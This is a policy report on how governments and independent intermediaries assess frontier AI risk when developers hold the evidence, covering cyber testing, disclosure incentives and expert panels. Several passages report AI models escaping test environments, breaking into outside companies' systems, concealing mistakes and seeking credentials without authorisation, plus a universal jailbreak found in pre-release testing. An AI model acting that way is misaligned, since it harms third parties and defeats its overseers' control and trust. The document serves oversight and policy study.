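# Independent assessment of frontier AI risk when developers hold the evidence

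## What an independent intermediary does

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that run on them. An agent is a program in which a model carries out long tasks on a computer with little human supervision. A small number of companies train these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and this report calls them developers. Governments must make decisions about frontier AI, but few can examine a model themselves. They rely on intermediaries, which gather technical evidence, judge it and say how sure they are. However, the developers being assessed hold much of that evidence.

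Four risks are at issue. An attacker could use a model to find and exploit weaknesses in software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. A novice could get expert help with a biological weapon, and several developers could not rule this out when they tested new models in 2025. AI systems could start operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Finally, developers already use AI to build their next models, which could speed up progress until human overseers can no longer keep pace.

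### One model on its way to a minister

Deciding whether a model may be released has a technical part (what can the model do, and would its safeguards stop people from misusing it?) and a political part (how much risk is acceptable, and who should bear it?). In a recent case, OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the developer, an intermediary and a minister each played a part.

Before release, OpenAI gave a version of the model to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose technical staff test frontier models. The cyber safeguards on that version were off so that AISI could test everything the model was able to do, including tasks it would otherwise refuse. An outsider cannot normally get such a version without the developer's cooperation.

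AISI contributed a test and a judgement about it. It ran the model in Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 out of 12 for the newer Astra and 11 out of 11 for the other.

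Those numbers alone could mislead a minister in either direction. AISI thought the models could do more than it had shown, and called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). On the other hand, a set-up error started the models deeper inside the network than AISI intended, the simulation had no human defenders, and the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has safeguards that the tested copy lacked. The finding is therefore strong evidence about what the model can do once it is inside a network, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous the released product is.

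AISI shared its findings with the prime minister, Andy Burnham, before publishing them on 1 December, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. By the time of publication, the model had been on the market for two weeks. OpenAI had made the release decision itself. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power even to make a company share a model, and AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers.

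The government was left to deal with everything around the release. The National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, told organisations to reassess their defences urgently. Burnham had already promised to seek an international agreement on AI during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

Elsewhere, the minister might have the power to allow or stop a model. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants Congress to let the US government halt the development of a model that has become too powerful to contain easily. Even with that power, a minister could not decide from test results alone. AISI can measure how often a model breaks into a network, but people whom voters can remove should decide how many break-ins a country should tolerate for the sake of the model's benefits.

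### Panels, institutes and evaluators

AISI is one kind of intermediary, a public institute. There are two others, and each can do something that the rest cannot.

An expert panel summarises existing research and does no testing of its own. The United Nations has a 40-member panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, covers topics from the security of AI systems to the economy and child safety. Such a panel is particularly well placed to speak to everybody for the science as a whole. The UN panel draws its members from all five UN regions and offers its findings to every government, which matters most to the many countries that cannot assess advanced AI for themselves. But a panel relies on what others have chosen to publish. The UN panel has itself noted that safety tools often depend on limited test data that companies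 disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*.

A public institute can have direct access to the model as part of the state. The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which gives it advantages an outside body would struggle to match. It built its recent test networks in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, which knows a good deal about how real attackers behave, and its directors can expect the prime minister to read their letters. It can also work with other governments' institutes. AISI and its American counterpart jointly produced NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Still, a public institute answers to one government first, though Burnham has said that he will open AISI's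 expertise to other countries.

A third-party evaluator is a non-governmental organisation, outside the developer, that tests models or reviews the developer's claims about them. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, is a well-known example; much of its work measures how long a task an AI agent can finish without help. Such an organisation can examine unpublished material without being part of any government. A developer that would hesitate to open its internal systems to a foreign government, or to its own, may open them to a non-profit, which can then give the same findings to several governments and the public. Amodei wants Congress to require developers to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access to internal systems and staff. METR has no official standing, so it cannot order anybody to produce a document, and no minister has to listen to it.

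The three depend on one another. Unless institutes and evaluators publish test results, a panel has little to summarise besides developers' own accounts. Each institute or evaluator sees only a few models under particular conditions, so they need a panel to work out whether their combined results support a general conclusion.

### What nobody knows and what only the developer knows

When an intermediary tells a minister that something is uncertain, it may mean either of two quite different things.

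Nobody knows whether the techniques that keep today's models in check will still work on much more capable ones. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), told Burnham that there is no reliable evidence that they will. The Straits Times quoted this passage in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The uncertainty is scientific, and OpenAI doesn't have the answer in its files because the more capable systems do not exist yet.

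Compare a number that OpenAI made public at about the same time. The company had proposed that the industry set limits on how capable AI systems may become, and that it measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads), the definition is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really did come in position i. A model that gave every correct token a one-in-ten chance would score 10, and lower is better. OpenAI published the scores of its own models over time. The scores come from the company's internal code, however, and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that draws on the news site TechCrunch. Whether the scores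 are right is no mystery of science. OpenAI can check, and nobody else can. This is uncertainty from withheld information.

Research reduces scientific uncertainty by producing new knowledge. But a government can't learn from outside research whether OpenAI calculated its perplexity scores correctly, because the scores depend on the model, the test text and how the software splits that text into tokens. Outsiders can estimate, but to know, they need access to those materials or to an assessor who has had access. Access can't replace research either, because a government could read every file OpenAI has and still not learn whether current safety techniques will work for a system that nobody has built.

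A single measure can involve both. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and that they miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI therefore does not know how closely perplexity tracks danger either, and verifying the scores would not settle the question.

There is also a middle case, in which the developer could find something out but has not run the test. Before AISI tried, probably nobody knew whether GPT-6.2 Astra could solve Zero Energy. Finding out required both research (AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the simulation) and access to a model without its cyber safeguards.

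A government that mistakes withheld information for scientific uncertainty will fund studies and wait for an answer that a company already has. Developers have some reason to let this happen, since, as Bengio and colleagues note, they have incentives to keep important information proprietary. The opposite mistake is to assume that developers are hiding the answer to every open question, and to demand documents that cannot contain it. Campaigners sometimes lean that way. In a letter to the US Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations claimed that neither the public nor lawmakers have "any meaningful insight" into what unreleased models can do. That claim is too strong where a public institute has tested a model before release and published its findings. It is closer to the truth about incidents inside the companies, where outsiders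 hear mostly what the developer decides to tell them.

### The evidence dilemma

Ministers must often decide before either kind of uncertainty is resolved. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess. A government that acts early on limited evidence may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The UN panel warns that clear evidence may arrive only when it is too late to use it.

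Evidence about AI capabilities can be out of date by the time a government acts on it. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's finding that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 the doubling time had dropped below five months. Suppose a panel stops taking evidence in December and publishes in February, and a government acts on its findings that October. Over those ten months, task length would grow about 2.4-fold if it doubled every eight months, but if it doubled every five, the government would be regulating systems that can handle tasks four times as long as those in the panel's evidence. Testers have the same problem. AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay unsolved for much longer, but GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in a little over five hours.

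The choice to "act or wait" arguably leaves out steps whose main purpose is to get better evidence, such as requiring incident reports. These steps are easier to reverse than a ban. The dilemma is also most acute when the uncertainty is scientific and evidence needs time to appear. If a developer already holds the relevant test results, waiting another year may not give the government access to them.

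An intermediary cannot remove the dilemma, but it can tell a minister which side the evidence favours. In their letter, AISI's directors said they believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could exceed people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham treated that as grounds for acting now, but another head of government could accept the same assessment and prefer to wait.

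### Independent of whom?

Each of these bodies lays claim to independence, and the word has at least three senses.

Independence from developers means that the company under assessment cannot shape the verdict. AISI belongs to no developer and gets its core funding from the state, but it relies on developers' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and they can withdraw it. In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly about to do so. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. OpenAI did let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release that November. Even an honest assessor in this position has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it assesses.

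Independence from governments means that no minister can dictate or suppress an intermediary's findings. AISI is a directorate of a government department, so it lacks this independence formally, however candid its staff may be. The British government wants growth from AI but has also put the dangers of AI at the top of its plans for the G20, so either a reassuring or an alarming finding could be politically useful to it. None of this is evidence that anyone has pressured AISI, but it does mean that readers in other countries have to take its freedom from pressure partly on trust.

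Independence from funders means that whoever pays cannot steer the work. This sense overlaps with the other two, because the funder may be a government, a developer or a private donor. For example, Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab develops defences against biological threats and does not assess models. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* calls it an independent non-profit. It is backed by £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it in computing, model credits and access to models. The lab may well run its own affairs, but it could hardly be considered independent of its funders if someone asked it to assess OpenAI's or Anthropic's models. Who should pay an assessor and who should choose it is a separate dispute.

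A body can be independent in one of these senses and compromised in another, as the *International AI Safety Report* illustrates. Its writers had full discretion over the content. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated the experts who advised them, AISI supplied part of the secretariat, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the draft. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate, which is about as much protection from governments and developers as a panel of this kind can expect. That discretion did not give them access to more evidence, because the report synthesises existing research, and much of what developers know has never been written up as research that outsiders can read.

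## What developers hold and what outsiders can infer

A developer gathers evidence about a model from early in its training until long after release. Some of it is in reports that an outsider with a copy could easily follow, and some is knowledge that employees haven't written down. The table below sorts this evidence into seven types. A training checkpoint, in the second row, is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests and screening what users type.

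| Evidence | Who holds it | What developers usually publish | What outsiders cannot settle without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release test results | The developer, plus any institute or evaluator that ran its own tests | Headline scores in a model report, with little on method | How dangerous was the model at release, and how hard did the testers push it? |
| Results from training checkpoints | The developer | Very little | Did a dangerous skill appear gradually or suddenly? |
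| Training data and methods | The developer; suppliers and contractors know parts | Broad descriptions | Had the model already seen the test questions? Did training reward bad behaviour? |
| Logs of internal use | The developer | A few summary figures | What do unreleased models do inside the company, and would staff notice if something went wrong? |
| Incident records | The developer, and sometimes the victim | Whatever the developer chooses to report | How often do models break out of their limits, and is it getting worse? |
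| Safeguard performance | The developer, plus outside testers for the versions they tried | A general description and the developer's own results | Would the safeguards on the released version stop a determined attacker? |
| Staff judgement | Individual employees | The company's official conclusion | Did the people who know the model best think it was safe, and who disagreed? |

### What outsiders can work out for themselves

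Anyone can test a model that is on sale. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how leading models behave as agents. The tracker found large differences in safety, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did worst. A government trying to identify the riskiest products on the market may learn more from a comparison like this than from developers' own reports, which often use different tests from one another.

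Checkpoints are harder for outsiders to replace. Suppose two models finish training with a score of 60% on a test of virology skills. One model's score rose steadily, while the other's stayed at 10% until the last tenth of training. The second model's developer has learned that a dangerous skill can appear with almost no warning, but an outsider who sees only the final scores would treat the two models alike. Outsiders can test each new release as a rough substitute, but releases come months apart and differ in many ways at once.

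A model can score well on a test from memory if its training data included the questions. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that no company adequately discloses how far its training data overlaps with its tests. Outsiders can avoid this problem by writing new questions, but that doesn't correct the scores the developer has already published.

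Outsiders have hardly any substitute for a developer's own logs of how it uses AI internally. When a public product misbehaves, users notice and complain, and the company often fixes it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a model used only inside the company produces no such signals. Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic has about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any given time. Anthropic volunteered that number, and nobody outside the company could have counted the agents otherwise. Judging whether AI is speeding up AI development faster than people can supervise it largely requires the developer's logs. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to report what internal models can do, how staff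 use them, what safety measures apply and who is in charge.

Outsiders can attack safeguards directly, but the developer may change them after the test. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in 2026, AISI tested its safeguards and found a universal jailbreak in six hours of expert work. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse across a whole area. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own campaigns with external testers confirmed this. AISI could not properly test the final version, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. The commentary also acknowledged that the repaired safeguards may well hold, and that OpenAI monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts.

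The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined 179 findings by outside testers that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, it found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the company. Some companies may have fixed the problem without announcing it, so the study is stronger evidence of how little outsiders can confirm than of how much developers ignore.

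The remaining evidence is the judgement of developers' staff. Frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law. Their employees can be wrong, and many have a financial stake in the release, but they know things that a table of scores doesn't show, such as which tests they had to rush and which results surprised them.

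### The findings that matter most

In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, August 2026), the computer security researcher Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are the hardest to verify. His examples are tests of unreleased models and containment experiments, which check whether a model stays inside the environment its testers built. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had just disclosed that research models had got out of such environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz gives the companies credit for reporting this, but says nobody outside them had any way to discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

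A plausible reason for the pattern is that worrying behaviour is likely to appear first in the newest models, before release, and in experiments that are dangerous to repeat. A university can check a claim about last year's model, but by then the claim matters less.

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's own security team noticed suspicious activity, as Freedman and Hadfield (2026) acknowledge in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. A victim can sometimes detect a break-in, but it will struggle to learn whose model was responsible or what the model was trying to do.

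Anthropic's case fits Holz's argument better. A contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet, and Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies. According to Freedman and Hadfield, nobody detected this at the time. Anthropic found out months later, when OpenAI's announcement prompted it to review its records. If an assessor had asked about break-ins before then, Anthropic would presumably have said, honestly but wrongly, that there were none, because nobody had checked the records for them.

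In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents from the previous six months. Scripps News reports that models in these incidents concealed mistakes, sought credentials without authorisation and uploaded files to the public internet. Outsiders can't infer from this count how often such incidents happen, because they don't know how much the models were running, how hard OpenAI looked or what it decided was too minor to mention. A developer that searches its logs carefully will report more incidents than a careless one, and could look worse as a result.

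### What model reports leave out

Developers are most forthcoming about pre-release tests, so outsiders can measure what they omit. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Under its 28 criteria, developers should report, for example, the exact version of the model they tested, whether safeguards were on, the number of questions and how well human experts do on them.

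*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They then invited each company to object.

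Of the 23 criteria in the tally, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight were met fully. The totals for any single benchmark were much lower. The o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, fully or in part, for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The Opus 4 report met at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark, and the Gemini report at most 5 of 19. No report gave an example question, fully described its elicitation (the effort testers make to bring out everything a model can do), or stated concretely what results would have changed the developer's conclusion.

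Omissions like these can change what a reader believes. OpenAI tested o3 on troubleshooting virology experiments, using a version of the test with one correct answer per question. o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1, which suggests that progress had stalled. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on a harder version that required them to pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had published nothing false, and SecureBio recommended the harder version only after the o3 report came out. But a government that relied on the report would have missed a real improvement in a dangerous skill.

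Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores, Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is rough on one test because the experts had faced a harder version. The same results can therefore support describing Gemini as somewhat better than the last model or as about as good as an expert, which would mean very different things to a biosecurity official.

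These models are now old, and three reports about one type of risk cannot represent the whole industry. Reed and colleagues chose companies that were already among the most open, and they have the impression that reports have become more detailed over time. The standard also measures only the reporting, so a careless test can score well if the developer describes it fully. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a related way of documenting AI tests, warns of "safetywashing", in which a developer passes off complete documentation as proof of rigorous testing.

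Wan and colleagues cover a much wider range of disclosures, scoring companies on 100 indicators that run from the sources of training data to policies for reporting misuse. The average across 13 companies was about 40 in 2025, down from 58 the year before. But they had changed many of the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the low average is stronger evidence of secrecy than the fall is. Some of the fall was real, since AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025. IBM scored 95, which suggests that secrecy is partly a choice, although IBM sells mainly to businesses and may have less to lose by being open. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*, they shared nothing about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them.

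In a newer count, the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. It found a published safety result for 31 of them, or 3.6%, and only nine had one at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models, which the companies may have tested privately or not at all. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, so its count can't show that Chinese developers are more secretive.

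### How to read silence

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that a seller who knows a product's quality can't hide it by saying nothing, provided that buyers can check whatever the seller does say.

Suppose four developers each have a test result that rates their model's danger from 1 (low) to 4 (high). If all of them stay silent, outsiders assume each model is average, a 2.5. The developers with a 1 and a 2 publish because their models are safer than that. Outsiders then know that the remaining results are a 3 and a 4 and assume 3.5 for each, so the developer with the 3 publishes too. This leaves one silent developer, and outsiders can infer that its result is a 4. In this world governments would hardly need disclosure laws, because outsiders could work out even the result that a developer withheld.

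Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that a seller's silence may not reveal bad news if outsiders don't know whether the seller has any information. A developer with a bad result can therefore stay silent and be mistaken for one that never ran the test.

How well it can hide depends on how common testing is. Let p be the chance, before anyone publishes, that a model has some hazardous capability. Let q be the chance that the developer holds an accurate test result. Assume it publishes that result only if it is reassuring. A hazardous model then always comes with silence, either because there was no test or because the developer kept the result back. A harmless model comes with silence only if there was no test, which has probability 1 − q. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

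P(hazard given silence) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Suppose 20 of 100 models are hazardous, so p = 0.2. If q = 0.9, the developers of 72 of the 80 harmless models publish a reassuring result. That leaves 28 silent cases, of which 20, or 71%, are hazardous. If q = 0.3, only 24 developers publish, and the 20 hazardous models make up just 26% of the 76 silent cases. Silence then raises a suspicious reader's estimate of the hazard from 20% to 26%, which is scarcely worth acting on. When q = 1, all the silent cases are hazardous, which is Grossman and Milgrom's result.

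If q is 0.3 and a government gets a list of which tests each developer ran, without the results, it can split the 76 silent cases into two groups. In six, the developer ran the test but did not report the result, and all six models are hazardous. In the other 70, the developer did not run the test, and 14 of the models are hazardous, which is the original 20%. The government can therefore identify six hazardous models from the list alone. To get such a list, it could require developers to register tests before running them, much as EU food law requires companies to give notice of certain safety studies in advance. A developer that fears the result might then skip the test, but the gap would be visible and an official could ask about it.

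The real world is messier than this model in several ways.

Developers do sometimes publish bad news, as the summer's disclosures showed. If they published half of their alarming results, the 71% would fall to 58%. If they published all of them, outsiders could infer nothing from silence, and the chance would return to 20%.

Tests tend to understate what a model can do, because testers may not have found the best way to bring out a capability. If a test misses a quarter of real hazards, a reassuring result still leaves about a 6% chance that the model is hazardous. Developers also rarely publish everything or nothing. A developer can publish an honest score from an easy version of a test, as happened with o3, without appearing to withhold results.

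The formula also treats q as the same for every model, but only the testing of harmless models affects the answer, because developers stay silent about a hazardous model whether or not they tested it. If developers save their most careful tests for models they already suspect, fewer harmless models will have results to publish, and silence will be weaker evidence of a hazard.

The biggest difficulty is that outsiders don't know q. Two officials could look at the same 813 undocumented Chinese releases and reach opposite conclusions, one assuming that the companies test nearly everything and the other that they test hardly anything, and the published count would not show which was right. Inferring q from a company's files can also overstate it, because a developer that has not read its own logs, like Anthropic before its review, has no findings to withhold or publish.

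### Good reasons to withhold

The model also includes the assumption that developers withhold only bad results, but they can have legitimate reasons to withhold good ones too. If they withhold 30% of their reassuring results for reasons unrelated to danger, and q is 0.9, the chance of a hazard given silence drops from 71% to 40%. A government that treats every silence as proof of a hazard will therefore often be wrong.

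The risk of misuse is the most serious of these reasons. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a biological weapon could serve as instructions for repeating the process. Even a sample question might point to a particular pathogen.

Trade secrets are also a fair concern. Training methods are expensive to develop and easy for rivals to copy once described, and the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full capabilities may be commercially valuable too. This reason deserves more suspicion than the first, because it brings the public little direct benefit and developers can use it to justify withholding almost anything. Security is a separate reason to withhold details, since an exact description of how safeguards detect attacks would help people evade them.

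*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both developers and evaluators need privacy. If a developer obtains an evaluator's questions, it can train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes the test much less useful.

These are reasons to withhold details, but they seldom justify hiding that a test took place, how many questions it had or whether safeguards were on. A developer can also black out the name of a pathogen and publish the rest of the question, as OpenAI has done.

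When details really are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent third party, such as a public institute, and include that party's statement in the model report. The third party can confirm, for example, that the elicitation followed good practice. The statement's value depends on what the third party saw, so readers need to know what it did not see. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers have only narrow rights to remove information from an outside assessment, and that the evaluators say whether any removal affects their conclusions.

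## Expert panels that work from published evidence

An expert panel normally sees none of the evidence that developers withhold. Governments still turn to panels for advice on AI, largely because panels have succeeded in advising them on climate change. Since 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has given almost every government the same account of what scientists know, and the UN's AI panel is in many ways modelled on it. But climate scientists can usually check one another's evidence, and this is much harder with frontier AI.

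### What a scientific adviser should do

Scholars use the term "science-policy brokerage" for the organised work of bringing scientific knowledge to policymakers and policymakers' questions to scientists. Roger Pielke Jr.'s *The Honest Broker* (2007) described four roles an adviser can play.

Suppose a minister is deciding whether to require safety tests before a frontier model goes on sale. A pure scientist publishes research on how models behave and leaves the minister to find it. A science arbiter answers the minister's factual questions, such as whether current tests can catch a model that hides its abilities. An issue advocate argues for one course of action, such as mandatory testing. An honest broker sets out the options (mandatory tests, voluntary tests, incident reporting, compulsory insurance and doing nothing) and the likely consequences of each, so the minister can choose according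 to her own values.

Pielke accepts open advocacy but objects to stealth advocacy, in which an adviser presents a political preference as though the science required it. He thinks honest brokers will usually be committees, since one person seldom knows all the options or sympathizes much with each of them. A science arbiter may be enough when people agree on the goal and the facts are fairly certain. Neither is true of frontier AI in general, so on Pielke's view an adviser should either advocate openly or lay out the options as an honest broker.

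*Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, 2001) describes an institution that could do this work. A boundary organisation brings together scientists, politicians and professionals who mediate between them to produce work that both sides can use, such as a report that a researcher would cite and a minister could act on. It is accountable to both sides. If it defers too much to the politicians, scientists stop lending it their names, and if it pleases only the scientists, politicians stop reading or funding its reports.

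In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, David Cash, William Clark and colleagues (2003) proposed three tests that can be used to judge how well such a body is doing. Credibility means the evidence and arguments are scientifically sound. Relevance, which they call salience, means the work deals with what decision-makers need to know. Legitimacy means the process was unbiased and treated people with different values and interests fairly.

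A change that improves an expert panel's report in one way usually weakens it in another. A second round of review makes an AI report more credible, but the models it describes may be off the market by the time it comes out. Inviting developers' engineers to help write it would bring in people who know the newest systems, but many readers would trust it less. While governments were still negotiating the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended a compromise, with an industry advisory council, a second council for civil society and no more than three experts with industry ties in any working group. An industry council might tell a panel where to look, but companies would still decide what to mention.

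Even excellent advice may not settle an argument. In *The Fifth Branch*, Sheila Jasanoff (1990) studied the scientific committees that advise American regulators and found that they not only reported facts but also negotiated which questions counted as scientific. Deciding how many successful break-ins to a simulated network show that a model is dangerous, for example, involves a view about how cautious to be, even though the question sounds technical.

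Daniel Sarewitz (2004) argued in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* that the world is complicated enough for each side in a dispute to find sound research that suits its values, so more research can give each side more evidence for its case. One of his examples was genetically modified crops, where plant geneticists and ecologists asked different questions about the same plants and reached different views of the danger. Sarewitz wanted people to argue openly about values first, then use science to pursue whatever goal they had chosen.

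People often share a goal, and then evidence can change their decisions. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985. In 1987 governments agreed to limit the chemicals suspected of damaging the layer, and in 1990, when the evidence was firmer, they tightened the limits. Substitutes for the chemicals were also becoming available, which may have made agreement easier. Hardly anyone in the AI debate wants a novice to be able to build a biological weapon, so evidence about whether models make this easier is worth having. Governments would still have to decide how much inconvenience legitimate biologists should put up with to prevent it.

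### How the climate panel writes a report

The IPCC does no research of its own. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change shows how it works.

The first step is scoping. Experts met in Addis Ababa in May 2017 to draft an outline, which the member governments approved that September. Governments therefore shape the questions, but do so before anyone knows what the chapters will conclude.

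Governments and observer organisations then nominated 2,858 people to write the three main reports of that cycle. Governments elect the scientists who lead the working groups, and these scientists chose 721 of the nominees, looking for a spread of expertise, regions and experience. The physical science report had 234 authors.

The authors then wrote a first draft, which outside experts reviewed, and a second, which experts and governments reviewed together. Reviewers sent in 78,007 comments. The authors have to respond to each one, and separate review editors check that they do. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and responses, so a reader can find out who objected to a sentence and why the authors kept it.

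Finally, government delegates must agree on the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Authors attend and can reject wording that the underlying chapters don't support. The delegates accept the chapters as a whole, without rewriting them. A government that still disagrees can have its objection recorded, and the report itself must represent genuine scientific disagreements.

Line-by-line approval is the most criticised part of this procedure and also one of the most useful. A government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of some scientists. But governments can also cut what embarrasses them. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead a chapter on international cooperation for the 2014 report, complained publicly that delegates had removed most of the substance from the corresponding part of the summary. The chapter was still published, although far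 fewer ministers will have read it. Governments mainly control what the summary emphasises, and anyone can compare it with the published chapters to see how they have used that power.

The approach is also slow. The IPCC's assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

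Governments founded IPBES, the IPCC's biodiversity counterpart, in 2012. Its assessments follow much the same process as the IPCC's and take about three years. A panel of scientists with equal numbers from each UN region selects the authors, mostly from governments' nominations, and governments again approve the summary. The biggest difference is that IPBES draws on the knowledge of indigenous peoples and local communities as well as journal articles. It has special procedures for gathering this knowledge and checking its use with the people who hold it. The AI panels could likewise use evidence from outside journals if they had rules about where that evidence came from.

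The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) served one legislature. Congress created it in 1972 under a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties. Congressional committees asked the questions, and OTA's staff wrote the studies and set up an advisory panel of experts and stakeholders for each one. The advisers commented on drafts but didn't have to agree with the result, so OTA had less need to weaken its findings to reach a consensus. Its reports typically laid out several options for Congress and the consequences of each without recommending one, so OTA is perhaps the closest any government has come to employing Pielke's honest broker.

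OTA could also use evidence that the public never saw. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter, who had access to classified studies, wrote a paper for OTA on President Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space. In the published paper, which contained no secrets, Carter was very sceptical of the plan. The Pentagon's missile defence office wanted the paper withdrawn, but OTA stood by it after outside experts reviewed it. Readers had to trust Carter about the classified studies, but he had read them and was not part of the programme.

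Congress stopped funding OTA in 1995, after the majority changed. Critics had complained that its studies often arrived too late to affect legislation. Its careful balance between the parties didn't save it, which fits Guston's account of what happens when one of the two sides no longer sees a need for the organisation.

### The two AI panels

Governments have much less control over the text of either AI panel than they have over the IPCC's summaries.

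| Body | Who sets the questions | Who chooses the experts | Who has the last word on the text | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments, after experts draft an outline | Scientists whom governments have elected | Governments, for the summary | Six to seven years |
| IPBES | Governments, after experts draft an outline | A regionally balanced panel of scientists | Governments, for the summary | About three years |
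| OTA | Committees of Congress | OTA's staff | OTA, under its congressional board | Often one to two years |
| *International AI Safety Report* | The writers, within a remit from the 2023 AI summit | The chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The chair | About a year |
| UN panel | The panel, within a General Assembly resolution | The Secretary-General recommends and the General Assembly appoints | The panel | A year, but four months for the first report |

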